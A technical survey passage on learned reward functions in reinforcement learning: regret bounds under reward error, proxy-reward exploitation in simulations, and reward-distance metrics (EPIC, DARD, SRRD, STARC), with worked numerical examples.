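A test on held-out data averages the reward's error, while training, as with Mirage, seeks out whatever the reward overrates.

Suppose an agent must choose once between A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The learned reward is exactly right about A and B but assigns 2.1 to C. If the agent is trained on the learned reward, it chooses C and gets 0 instead of 2, however rare C is in the data.

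| Share of C in the data | Average error | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.021 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.0021 | 2 |

A low error does guarantee something if the data cover every option. Let ε be the average absolute error and p the share of the rarest option. For the agent to choose a worse option over the best one, the errors on those two options must together be at least as large as the loss. Each of them has a weight of at least p in the average, so

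regret ≤ ε / p

If the rarest option makes up 1% of the data, an average error below 0.02 rules out a loss of 2. As with EPIC's bound, regret goes to zero as the error does, but no single error threshold is safe for all data, because the rarest option's share, p, can always be smaller. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) warns in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

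More data doesn't necessarily help either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, in one problem with four actions, an agent that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. In the usual model of noisy choices, an option worth 1 less than another still wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Suppose the labeller compares the worse option only once, with the best one, and the worse option wins. The best fit then gives it the highest reward that the model allows, even after thousands of comparisons among the other options. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a margin from each option's estimated reward,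 with a larger margin for options with less data. In their four-action example, regret then falls in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons.

For policies that act over many steps, the main question is how far the new policy moves from the behaviour in the data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy and the correlation r between the learned and true rewards on its behaviour. Let Δ̂ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in average learned reward, and Δ its gain in average true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

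Δ ≥ (Δ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

For each step, consider the ratio of how often the new policy makes it to how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's steps, minus 1. The factor K in EPIC's bound caps a similar ratio.

Suppose r is 0.95 and the rewards follow a bell curve. If the new policy takes only the half of the base policy's steps with the highest learned reward, the ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. The learned reward rises by 0.80, and the true reward must rise by at least (0.80 − 0.31)/0.95 = 0.51. If the new policy takes only the top 1%, the learned reward rises by 2.67, but χ² is 99. The lower bound is (2.67 − 3.11)/0.95 = −0.46, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy. If the new policy takes steps that the base policy never takes, the formula gives no lower bound.

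*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both derive bounds that combine the reward's error on some dataset with a factor for how badly that dataset covers the new policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars are used to keep motorway traffic flowing. The reward was average speed, a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. Policies trained on it without a penalty blocked the on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway moved fast. Their median true return over five seeds was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −1,150 for policies trained with a penalty based on χ².

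To apply the penalty, they trained a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and updated it throughout training. Tien and colleagues had tried a similar penalty, but they trained the network beforehand and left it fixed. The policies exploited that network's errors too and did even worse. A penalty also leaves the reward unchanged, so anyone who later trains on that reward without the penalty will run into the same fault.

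### Failures that grow together with success

Retraining can reveal a fault only if the tester measures the right thing. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned existing robot policies on frozen rewards instead of training from scratch. Its main reward was Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer. The table gives averages over five training runs per reward.

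| | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change with the true reward | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A tester who tracked only success would have approved of Robometer. It also scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were runs in which the robot achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. It scored successes above runs that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

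Luo and colleagues' explanation is that training at first makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average of all the runs it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so both outcomes grew more common at the expense of runs that achieved little. Training on the true reward served as the control, which ties the extra failures to Robometer. The effect carried over to a real robot, where the wrong-drawer rate over 120 trials was 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward.

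The rule also provides a test that can be run before training. The tester runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes and compares the average scores. This took 120 to 512 runs of the policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The test predicted correctly in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. However, the tester has to know which kind of failure to label, and fine-tuning can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

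### What a correction leaves for the next policy

After a correction, the robot arm's existing policy is like McKinney and colleagues' sampler. It may go around the laptop because of behavior it learned from earlier versions of the reward. A new policy trained on the stored reward lacks that behavior and learns only from the reward, including the parts that no correction changed.

Correcting a reward can also damage the parts that were right. *FLoRA* (2025) calls this "catastrophic reward forgetting". In its experiments, using earlier methods to adapt a robot's reward model to a small set of new preferences severely degraded the original reward, and the robot lost behaviour it had already learned.

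*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method meant to limit such damage by adding a learned correction, g(s, a, s′), to the original reward. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, compares its runs with those of a reference policy, and refits g. The method keeps g close to zero where the original reward already ranked a pair of runs correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it tends to lower the reward of the worse run, because raising the reward of the better one could lead later policies to copy the reference policy's mistakes.

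Citing McKinney and colleagues' results, they then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with three seeds. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, the new policies were nearly optimal. The true reward generated all the preferences, so the experiments didn't include human error.

With much longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible for someone who needs a working policy, but the insulin result suggests that the repaired reward still has a fault that shorter training doesn't expose. Scoring the early and late insulin policies by the repaired reward would test this.

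The main comparison of methods averages the results from nine seeds after dropping the two best and two worst. This average is a stable measure of typical performance, but a tester looking for rare collapses needs the dropped results.

At Tien and colleagues' scale of a million steps for each of three seeds, retraining after each of 20 corrections would take 60 million steps in a single environment. *PoEM* (2026) describes a way to predict the result without training. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its best policy is a combination of the policies already trained on them, and the method estimates the weights from samples. The experiments covered text, mathematical reasoning, tool use and images, but not robots. If a correction taught the robot about something its earlier rewards ignored, the new reward would not be a weighted sum of them, and the prediction would be only approximate.

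## A simulated robot arm: DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

A distance between rewards would spare the teacher a round of training after every correction. But EPIC has a weakness when the rewards are fitted networks rather than handwritten formulas. To remove shaping, it averages over random moves, most of which can't happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A formula such as "2 for reaching A" gives a sensible value for that move, but a network's output is arbitrary because the move is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in its training data.

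Suppose a robot in a corridor of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99, can step left, step right or stay put. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, only 298 are moves the robot can make in a single step. EPIC averages the reward over moves from cell 1 to all 100 cells, but the robot can make only three of those moves. If the reward is a network trained on the robot's own runs, its values for the other 97 are guesses.

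Gleave and colleagues advise leaving impossible moves out of the transitions on which EPIC correlates the two rewards, and a tester can do this by taking those transitions from real runs. It is harder to keep impossible moves out of the averages used to compute every canonical value, because the shaping cancels only if the next state is drawn from the same distribution regardless of the state before it.

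### Next states from a transition model

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It needs a *transition model* T, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The two canonical forms look much alike. Each is the sum of four terms:

| Term | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the transition itself | R(s, a, s′) | R(s, a, s′) |
| Average for leaving s′ | γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γE[R(s′, A, S″)] |
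| Average for leaving s | −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −E[R(s, A, S′)] |
| Last term | −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] |

DARD replaces EPIC's random states with states that T predicts. S′ is the predicted state after a random action in s, and S″ is the predicted state after a random action in s′. The rest of the calculation is the same.

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is zero everywhere, γ is 0.9, and we add shaping with a potential equal to the cell number. A robot that moves from cell 1 to cell 2 then gets a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. DARD's terms should cancel this shaping and bring the reward back to zero.

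| Term | Moves in the average | Average reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| γR(s′, A, S″) | 2 to 1, 2 or 3 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| −R(s, A, S′) | 1 to 0, 1 or 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −γR(S′, A, S″) | 0, 1 or 2 to 1, 2 or 3 | 0.8 | −0.72 |

The contributions add up to zero. The averages for leaving cells 1 and 2 now use only moves the robot can make. Three of the nine pairs in the last term are still impossible, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 3, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. But no jump is longer than three cells, whereas the random jumps in EPIC's averages cover 33 cells on average, so a network is more likely to give reasonable values for DARD's jumps.

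Leaving out the last term would not help, because in DARD it differs from one transition to the next. Without it, the example would end at 0.72 instead of zero. In EPIC the term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation.

The cancellation works for any transition model T, so a poor one can't make two equivalent rewards look different. It can still distort the distance between rewards that are not equivalent.

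### Bouncing balls and a reaching arm

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among other balls that move at random, and a new goal appears each time it reaches one. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. They ran the procedure with five random seeds, each time collecting new data, learning the rewards, measuring the distances and training one policy on each reward.

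They learned one reward by regression on step-by-step values of a shaped version of the true reward, and another from synthetic preferences between short runs. They also made some rewards as checks. One equals the shaped reward on every possible transition and random noise on every impossible one. Another was learned by the same kind of regression, but on shuffled data that pair each state with actions and next states from other transitions, as EPIC's averages do. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, times 1000, on transitions from random actions, and the average true return of the trained policies.

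| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
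| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the regression reward and the true reward was 0.69, almost as large as for an unrelated reward. Yet policies trained on the regression reward did better than policies trained on the true reward, because the regression reward's shaping makes it easier to learn from. Training the same kind of network on shuffled data reduced the distance to 0.014. Since only the training data had changed, the impossible transitions must have caused nearly all of the error. Shuffling is impractical in ordinary use because someone has to supply rewards for the shuffled transitions. A program can calculate these rewards if it has a formula, but a person can hardly rate impossible movements, such as a robot teleporting.

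EPIC's error on the noise reward comes from averaging the reward over thousands of moves, nearly all of them impossible. The noise averages out to about zero, so nothing is left to cancel the shaping. EPIC's distance is 0.642, the same as the Pearson distance without canonicalisation. In Reacher, canonicalisation made the result worse, raising the distance from 0.368 (plain Pearson) to 0.529 (EPIC), probably because the formula still changed the true reward but failed to correct the other one.

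The Bouncing Balls result is partly due to the experiment's design. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the network inputs that would make it vulnerable, including the squared distance between the balls' positions in s and s′. If a ball jumps 100 times as far as usual, that input becomes 10,000 times as large. In Reacher, the network received only the state, action and next state, and EPIC's error for the regression reward was much smaller, though still serious.

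### A small gap in distance, a large gap in return

In Reacher, EPIC ranked the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165) than the regression reward (0.182), although the policy trained on the preference reward returned 32.8 and the one trained on the regression reward returned 82.3. The standard errors of the two distances are about 0.004 and 0.011, so EPIC's result is closer to a tie than to a clear error. The EPIC distances were also nearly tied on transitions from an expert policy, at 0.170 and 0.175. DARD correctly ranked the regression reward closer on both kinds of data, by several standard errors.

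DARD's margin is small, however. Its distances of 0.0497 for the regression reward and 0.0635 for the preference reward correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992 with the true reward, although the return fell by 60% from the first to the second. A tester could not have confidently set a threshold between them. The regression reward trained on shuffled data had a distance of 0.031, which is 0.019 below that of the ordinary regression reward. This gap is larger than the 0.014 between regression and preferences, yet it came with no loss of return. Wulfe and colleagues think the larger gap comes from slightly impossible moves in DARD's last term. If so, the error that impossible transitions still cause is as large as the difference DARD detected.

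On expert data the distances were 0.130, 0.184 and 0.251. The order was the same but the distances were three to four times as large, so a tester can't reuse a threshold from one kind of data on another either.

The preference reward may have failed because of a concentrated fault like Mirage's, or because it was hard to train on. Wulfe and colleagues trained only one policy on each learned reward, and they don't report how the policies scored under the learned reward. Tien and colleagues used that check to distinguish a bad reward from failed training.

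A larger test in Reacher used 128 random rewards, each a weighted sum of three parts: closeness to the target, effort, and a bonus for arriving, which could be negative. Rewards with small DARD distances generally led to high returns. Much of this relationship came from the sign of the bonus, since an agent that loses reward for arriving learns to stay away. Some rewards with small distances still produced poor policies because they consisted mostly of the bonus, so the agent seldom got feedback and training was too short for it to succeed. Others had large distances but produced good policies, because they differed from the true reward mainly in how little they penalised effort. All the rewards were formulas, so the test shows that DARD can predict returns but not that it works when a neural network estimates the reward.

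### How DARD behaves with less data and more joints

Wulfe and colleagues also drew 100 samples at each of several sizes to see how much the distances varied. For the true reward with added noise, EPIC and DARD varied about equally. For the regression reward, DARD varied less, because EPIC's values depended on which impossible moves happened to be in the sample. With training on shuffled data, EPIC varied less, because its imagined moves then act as extra data. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers had to use expert runs for this test because small samples of random actions often contained no reward, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

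DARD's last term averages over every pair of actions, one from s and one from s′, for every transition in the sample. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers used 100,000 transitions and 64 actions, with eight values along each of two axes. This requires 64² × 100,000, or about 410 million, evaluations of the reward, fewer than the billion in the slow version of EPIC. But a grid of actions grows quickly as axes are added. An arm with seven joints and eight values for each has about two million possible actions, and over four trillion pairs. A tester would have to draw a few actions at random instead, which would make the estimate noisier.

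### When the transition model is learned

Most real robots have no exact transition model. For Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues first used the simulator as the model, then replaced it with a network trained on random actions. When they measured the distances on random actions, the results hardly changed (0.047 for regression and 0.063 for preferences). DARD uses predictions only one step ahead, so the model's errors don't build up as they would over a whole predicted run.

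On expert data, the learned model made both rewards look better than they were. The regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210. An expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, where the reward depends mostly on whether the tip is just inside or just outside the target zone. The learned model tended to predict positions too far from the target, where rewards are easier to get right, so DARD compared each reward with the true one less often in the places where they disagreed. The model made this error because it was trained with squared error, which gives very little weight to errors in distances that are already near zero.

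The two rewards stayed in the same order, but looking at the predictions would not have revealed the problem. In a video on the project page of *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, the arm takes random actions, and its predicted and real positions nearly match except in some fast movements. An error too small to see can still move the tip across the edge of the target zone.

Wulfe and colleagues describe a worse case that they did not test. If a self-driving car's transition model is trained on data with few collisions and never predicts one, DARD may assign a distance of zero to two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions. DARD still detects the difference if the comparison sample includes collisions, because it also evaluates the rewards directly on each sampled transition. A tester therefore needs to include rare, dangerous transitions in the sample rather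 than rely on the model to predict them.

### When every step looks the same

DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC. For a reward learned by regression there, DARD gave a distance of 0.195 on random actions and 0.480 on expert runs, against EPIC's 0.015 and 0.034. Policies trained on this reward did somewhat worse than policies trained on the true one (−8.0 against −4.7), but the reward was not nearly as bad as DARD's 0.480 suggests.

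DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby moves, which leaves mainly the differences between one small step and another. Suppose the true reward is the negative distance to the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across the whole sample, and the network that learns it makes independent errors of 0.005 on each transition. A direct comparison would put the true and learned rewards about 0.008 apart. But if the possible steps from any one place differ in reward by 0.006, the errors are nearly as large as these differences. After the subtraction, the correlation between the two rewards falls to 0.77 and the distance between them rises to 0.34. With steps five times as long, the differences grow to 0.03 and the DARD distance drops to 0.08.

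Wulfe and colleagues saw the same pattern when they lengthened the maze's time steps by a factor of five. DARD's distance on random actions fell from 0.195 to 0.016, not far from EPIC's 0.006. They had already adapted Reacher for this reason, adding the bonus for arriving and lengthening the interval between states from two simulator steps to five. So the arm experiment tests DARD under conditions they had made suitable for it. A real arm that takes many small steps per second, with a reward that changes smoothly along its path, is more like the original maze.

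EPIC also had an advantage in the maze. The true reward there doesn't depend on the next state, so the fitted networks depended on it very little, and impossible next states had little effect on EPIC's results. The shape of the reward matters as much as the choice of metric. EPIC is at risk of error when a network relies heavily on the next state, as is DARD when neighbouring steps earn almost the same reward.

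### Moves that are impossible today

DARD's accuracy depends on the robot working under roughly the dynamics described by T. For example, the noise reward's DARD distance from the true reward is exactly zero, which is correct as long as the impossible moves stay impossible. If someone opens a door between cells 10 and 60 of the corridor, the reward for going through it is noise, which the distance of zero doesn't reflect.

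The right distance therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the reward only has to be fixed in one environment, the value the network gives to a teleporting robot doesn't matter, and a large EPIC distance caused by such values is a false alarm. If the reward has to be fixed in every environment, an arbitrary value for a move that may become possible is a real fault.

However, EPIC does not reliably detect that fault. Testers usually correlate the rewards on transitions from actual runs, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still did in 2026. Impossible moves then affect the distance only through the averages EPIC computes, where errors can cancel. Suppose the true reward depends only on the next state, the learned reward matches it on all possible moves but is noise on the rest, and neither contains shaping. The amount EPIC subtracts from each reward is then roughly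 the same for every state, so the two rewards correlate perfectly and the distance is about zero. To catch the noise, the tester would have to include impossible moves in the coverage distribution.

A tester who expects a particular change can give DARD a transition model of the changed environment. In the corridor, that means adding the door to T and adding some moves through it to the sample. The robot doesn't have to go through the door, and nobody has to train a policy. This works only for changes the tester has thought of.

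Neither distance helps if the laptop was in the same place throughout the data. In practice, EPIC draws its random states from the data, so it can pair those states in new ways but can't add new ones. DARD has the same limit unless its transition model happens to predict that the laptop moves.

### Comparing rewards from a log

So far the tester has been able to evaluate both rewards on any transition, even if some of the resulting values are useless. Sometimes, though, the tester has only a log, which gives rewards just for the transitions it records. Yu and colleagues consider distance metrics particularly suitable for datasets that contain true rewards, because the tester can then compare rewards without training a policy. But EPIC's averages require rewards for transitions that such a log doesn't contain.

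In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) call this problem *transition sparsity*. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 cells and at least 10,000 transitions between them. If the agent can only step up, down, left or right, fewer than 400 of these are feasible, and recording more data won't change that. Feasible transitions can also be missing because the log is too short.

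A small example with eight states and one action shows the effect on EPIC. The true reward is 1 for every move, γ is 0.5, and the researchers added random shaping with potentials of up to 20. The canonical value of a move should always be 1 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0. They computed it for the same move in 1,000 simulations, each with different potentials.

| Transitions missing from the log | Spread of EPIC's canonical value (standard deviation) |
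|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 33% | 2.84 |
| 77% | 7.36 |

When most of the log is missing, the leftover shaping is several times larger than the reward. DARD and SRRD, the researchers' own method, had smaller spreads.

Some of EPIC's trouble comes from the way its averages were estimated. Suppose a state has a potential of 20, so shaping lowers every reward for leaving it by 20. The average reward for leaving the state should also drop by 20, and subtracting it removes the shaping. If the log contains only two of the eight moves out of that state but the calculation still divides by eight, the average drops by only 5, and 15 points of shaping remain. Dividing by the number of moves actually in the log avoids this. In a further test, Nyanhongo and colleagues found that this correction usually made all three distances more accurate when data were sparse. SRRD still did best, especially when the log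 covered 20% of transitions or less.

Even with correct division, some potentials remain, because the logged moves out of different states lead to different places. In the corridor, the average for leaving cell 1 includes the potentials of cells 0 to 2, and the average for leaving cell 90 includes those of cells 89 to 91. The remaining potentials vary from transition to transition, so they affect the correlation.

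### The extra terms in SRRD

SRRD, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, starts with four terms like those of EPIC and DARD and then adds four more to remove the leftovers:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

Each numbered S is a set of states from the log. S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s, leaving out states where a run ends. S₃ contains every state where a logged move starts, and S₄ every state where one ends. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂.

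After the first four terms, shaping with a potential Φ leaves γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂), where each Φ(Sᵢ) is the average of Φ over the set Sᵢ. Each added term covers moves that start in one of these four sets. It cancels that set's potential but introduces a new one for the states where the moves end.

| Added term | Cancels | Introduces |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
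| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²Φ(S₄) | −γ³Φ(S₅) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) | γ²Φ(S₆) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |

The potentials in the last column cancel in pairs because the researchers chose the same end states for two terms with opposite signs. They could instead have kept adding terms, which multiplies the remaining shaping by another factor of γ each round, but each round also takes more computation, so they stopped after one.

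All this assumes that the log contains a reward for every move in every average. The log is least likely to contain the moves from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, which combine starting points and end points from different parts of the log. It will usually contain a few of them, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃, but in a large grid most will be missing.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove bounds on the relative error that missing moves cause. The bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the size of the largest potential and Z is the size of the largest unshaped reward. This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leftover shaping has the same worst-case limit, 2M, for all three methods. Each bound is this limit divided by the largest value the canonical reward could take, which is Z times the number of terms in the method's formula. EPIC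 has two terms, DARD three and SRRD six, so SRRD's bound is lower only because its formula has more terms. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

The extra terms also take more computation. For N_V transitions and N_M state–action pairs, the work for EPIC grows with N_V × N_M or N_M², whichever is larger. For DARD and SRRD, it grows with N_V × N_M². With 100 of each, EPIC needs on the order of ten thousand evaluations and the other two need a million. With 32,768 of each, the batch size in the slow version of EPIC, those numbers would rise to about a billion and 35 trillion, so a tester using SRRD has to use much smaller batches.

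### How well SRRD removes shaping

The main tests used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified, grid-based version of Bouncing Balls. Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward and a shaped copy of it, recorded between 1 and 2,000 runs from each, and computed the distances from what the two logs had in common. The correct distance was always zero, and SRRD approached it with the least coverage, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the logs always covered less than 10% of transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation with no correction for shaping.

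These conditions favoured a method that removes shaping, since the shaping was up to five times as large as the reward. When the researchers also added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all four methods, including the plain correlation, performed about equally.

They also used regression to fill the gaps in the log. This helped when the reward was a simple polynomial in the agent's position and hurt when it was random or followed a sine wave. Filling the gaps brings back the problem that Wulfe and colleagues found, because the regression has to estimate rewards for moves unlike any in the log.

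In a smaller experiment on a 15-by-15 grid, the researchers compared two shaped samples of a single learned reward, whose distance should be zero. SRRD put them about 0.58 apart even with every feasible transition available. With partial logs from four different policies, SRRD's distances ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70. The researchers use 0.58 as the benchmark and measure how far the distances from partial logs depart from it. That benchmark is a problem for someone checking a corrected reward, because an unrelated reward would score 0.71, so a harmless change could look almost as bad as a completely wrong reward.

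### Telling agents apart by their rewards

For more realistic data, Nyanhongo and colleagues used the distances to classify rewards by agent. They computed rewards from the recorded behaviour of several agents, held some out, and assigned each held-out reward to the agent with the most rewards among its nearest neighbours. A better distance should put rewards from the same agent closer together.

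The researchers used seven domains, two of them especially close to practical use. Robomimic is a collection of recorded robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a cube, and the classifier had to tell apart a single human expert, a group of people of mixed skill, and a machine. MIMIC-IV is a collection of hospital records, and the researchers used those of 409 patients in five disease groups. The rewards came from a simple outcome score or from a method that learns them from behaviour, such as AIRL or PTIRL. PTIRL looks for rewards that rank one agent's runs above those of the others.

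| Data and reward | No correction | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, task completed | 78.2% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, AIRL | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Robomimic, PTIRL | 80.3% | 83.6% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| MIMIC-IV, patient survived | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| MIMIC-IV, AIRL | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, PTIRL | 58.9% | 61.4% | 60.3% | 60.9% |

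SRRD was usually the most accurate, but only by a few points, and EPIC was slightly ahead on one of the hospital rewards. The largest disease group has 187 of the 409 patients, so always guessing that group would be right 46% of the time. Across all seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD beat EPIC significantly in 22 of 28 comparisons and DARD in 24. The significance tests treat the 200 repetitions as independent, but in MIMIC-IV every repetition used the same 409 patients, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

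Classification is also a less demanding use of a distance than a safety check. It only requires two rewards from the same agent to be closer than two from different agents, so an error that inflates all the distances equally doesn't affect the result. The researchers didn't train policies on the rewards they compared, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small SRRD distance from the intended reward is associated with good behaviour.

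SRRD has a proven regret bound of the same form as EPIC's, but with a factor of 32 instead of 16 because SRRD's canonical form has eight terms instead of four. When the log contains every transition, SRRD and EPIC give the same canonical rewards, so SRRD's bound for the A/B/C agent is twice EPIC's, which was already far too loose to be useful to a tester.

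## Random small environments: STARC and what a distance can guarantee

EPIC and SRRD have regret bounds that are too loose to use, and Wulfe and colleagues proved none for DARD. Skalse and colleagues first set out the conditions under which a small distance implies low regret and a large distance implies high regret, then built a family of distances that satisfies both. They call it STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each STARC distance is specific to one environment's dynamics and discount.

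### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC distance takes three steps. It rewrites each reward in a canonical form, divides the result by its size, and measures how far apart the two results are. EPIC follows the same steps, but its canonical form removes only potential shaping. STARC's canonical form also removes *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average:

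E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's dynamics. The earlier swap of rewards between B and C is an example, which no rollout could detect while both states were equally likely. Changing the rewards of impossible transitions is another example.

Skalse and colleagues rely on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Converting each reward to a canonical form that removes shaping and redistribution, then dividing to remove scale, therefore leaves only differences that affect the ranking.

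The most practical canonical form is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the average return, under R, of a fixed policy that starts in s. The tester can choose any policy, such as one that acts at random, but must use the same one for both rewards. VAL then measures how much an agent gains by taking action a once and following the policy afterwards, compared with following the policy from the start.

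Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ changes the reward by γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) and lowers V(s) by Φ(s). The −V(s) term therefore changes by +Φ(s) and the γV(S′) term by −γΦ(S′), so the three changes cancel.

STARC removes many more dimensions from a reward than EPIC does. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 dimensions. Shaping accounts for 32 of these and redistribution for 3,968, so only 96 affect the ranking of policies. EPIC removes the 32 shaping dimensions and compares rewards in the other 4,064.

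### One pair of rewards in three environments

In the A/B/C example, suppose the agent can go to any state at each step, γ = 0.9, and the fixed policy chooses at random. The intended reward averages 1 per step, so V is 10 in every state. The canonical values are then 2 − 10 + 9 = 1 for going to A, 0 for going to B and −1 for going to C. For the learned reward, they are 1, −1 and 0. EPIC gave the same values. If we scale both lists to length 1 and halve the straight-line distance between them, so that opposite rewards are 1 apart, the STARC distance is also 0.5.

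Now suppose a wall makes C unreachable. STARC drops unreachable states, which leaves an intended reward of 2 for A and 1 for B, and a learned reward of 2 for A and 0 for B. Both rewards rank policies by time spent in A, so the distance is zero.

| Environment | Intended reward, canonical | Learned reward, canonical | STARC distance | EPIC distance, uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states reachable | A 1, B 0, C −1 | A 1, B −1, C 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
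| C unreachable | A 0.5, B −0.5 | A 1, B −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A unreachable | B 0.5, C −0.5 | B −0.5, C 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A distance of zero is correct for that environment because C is unreachable, but it gives the tester no warning of what would happen if someone opened the way to C and blocked A. EPIC's distance of 0.5 signals a risk, although the tester can't tell from it which change would be dangerous.

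Skalse and colleagues do not see the dependence on the dynamics as a meaningful limitation, because a tester can compute the distance using the dynamics of the robot's working environment. VAL needs only samples from that environment, not a formula for its dynamics. As with DARD's transition model, this approach covers only changes that the tester has thought of and can simulate.

### When a distance is sound and complete

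The two conditions use a broader notion of regret than the one used so far. If the learned reward R̂ rates any policy π₂ at least as highly as another policy π₁, an agent that trusts R̂ could move from π₁ to π₂ and lose G_R(π₁) − G_R(π₂) under the intended reward R. Dividing this loss by the range of possible returns under R, max G_R − min G_R, gives it as a fraction of the largest possible loss.

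A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that every such pair of policies satisfies

G_R(π₁) − G_R(π₂) ≤ U · (max G_R − min G_R) · d(R, R̂)

It is *complete* if there is a constant L > 0 such that at least one such pair satisfies

G_R(π₁) − G_R(π₂) ≥ L · (max G_R − min G_R) · d(R, R̂)

The constants can depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Soundness means that a small distance is enough to guarantee low worst-case regret, and completeness means that low worst-case regret requires a small distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

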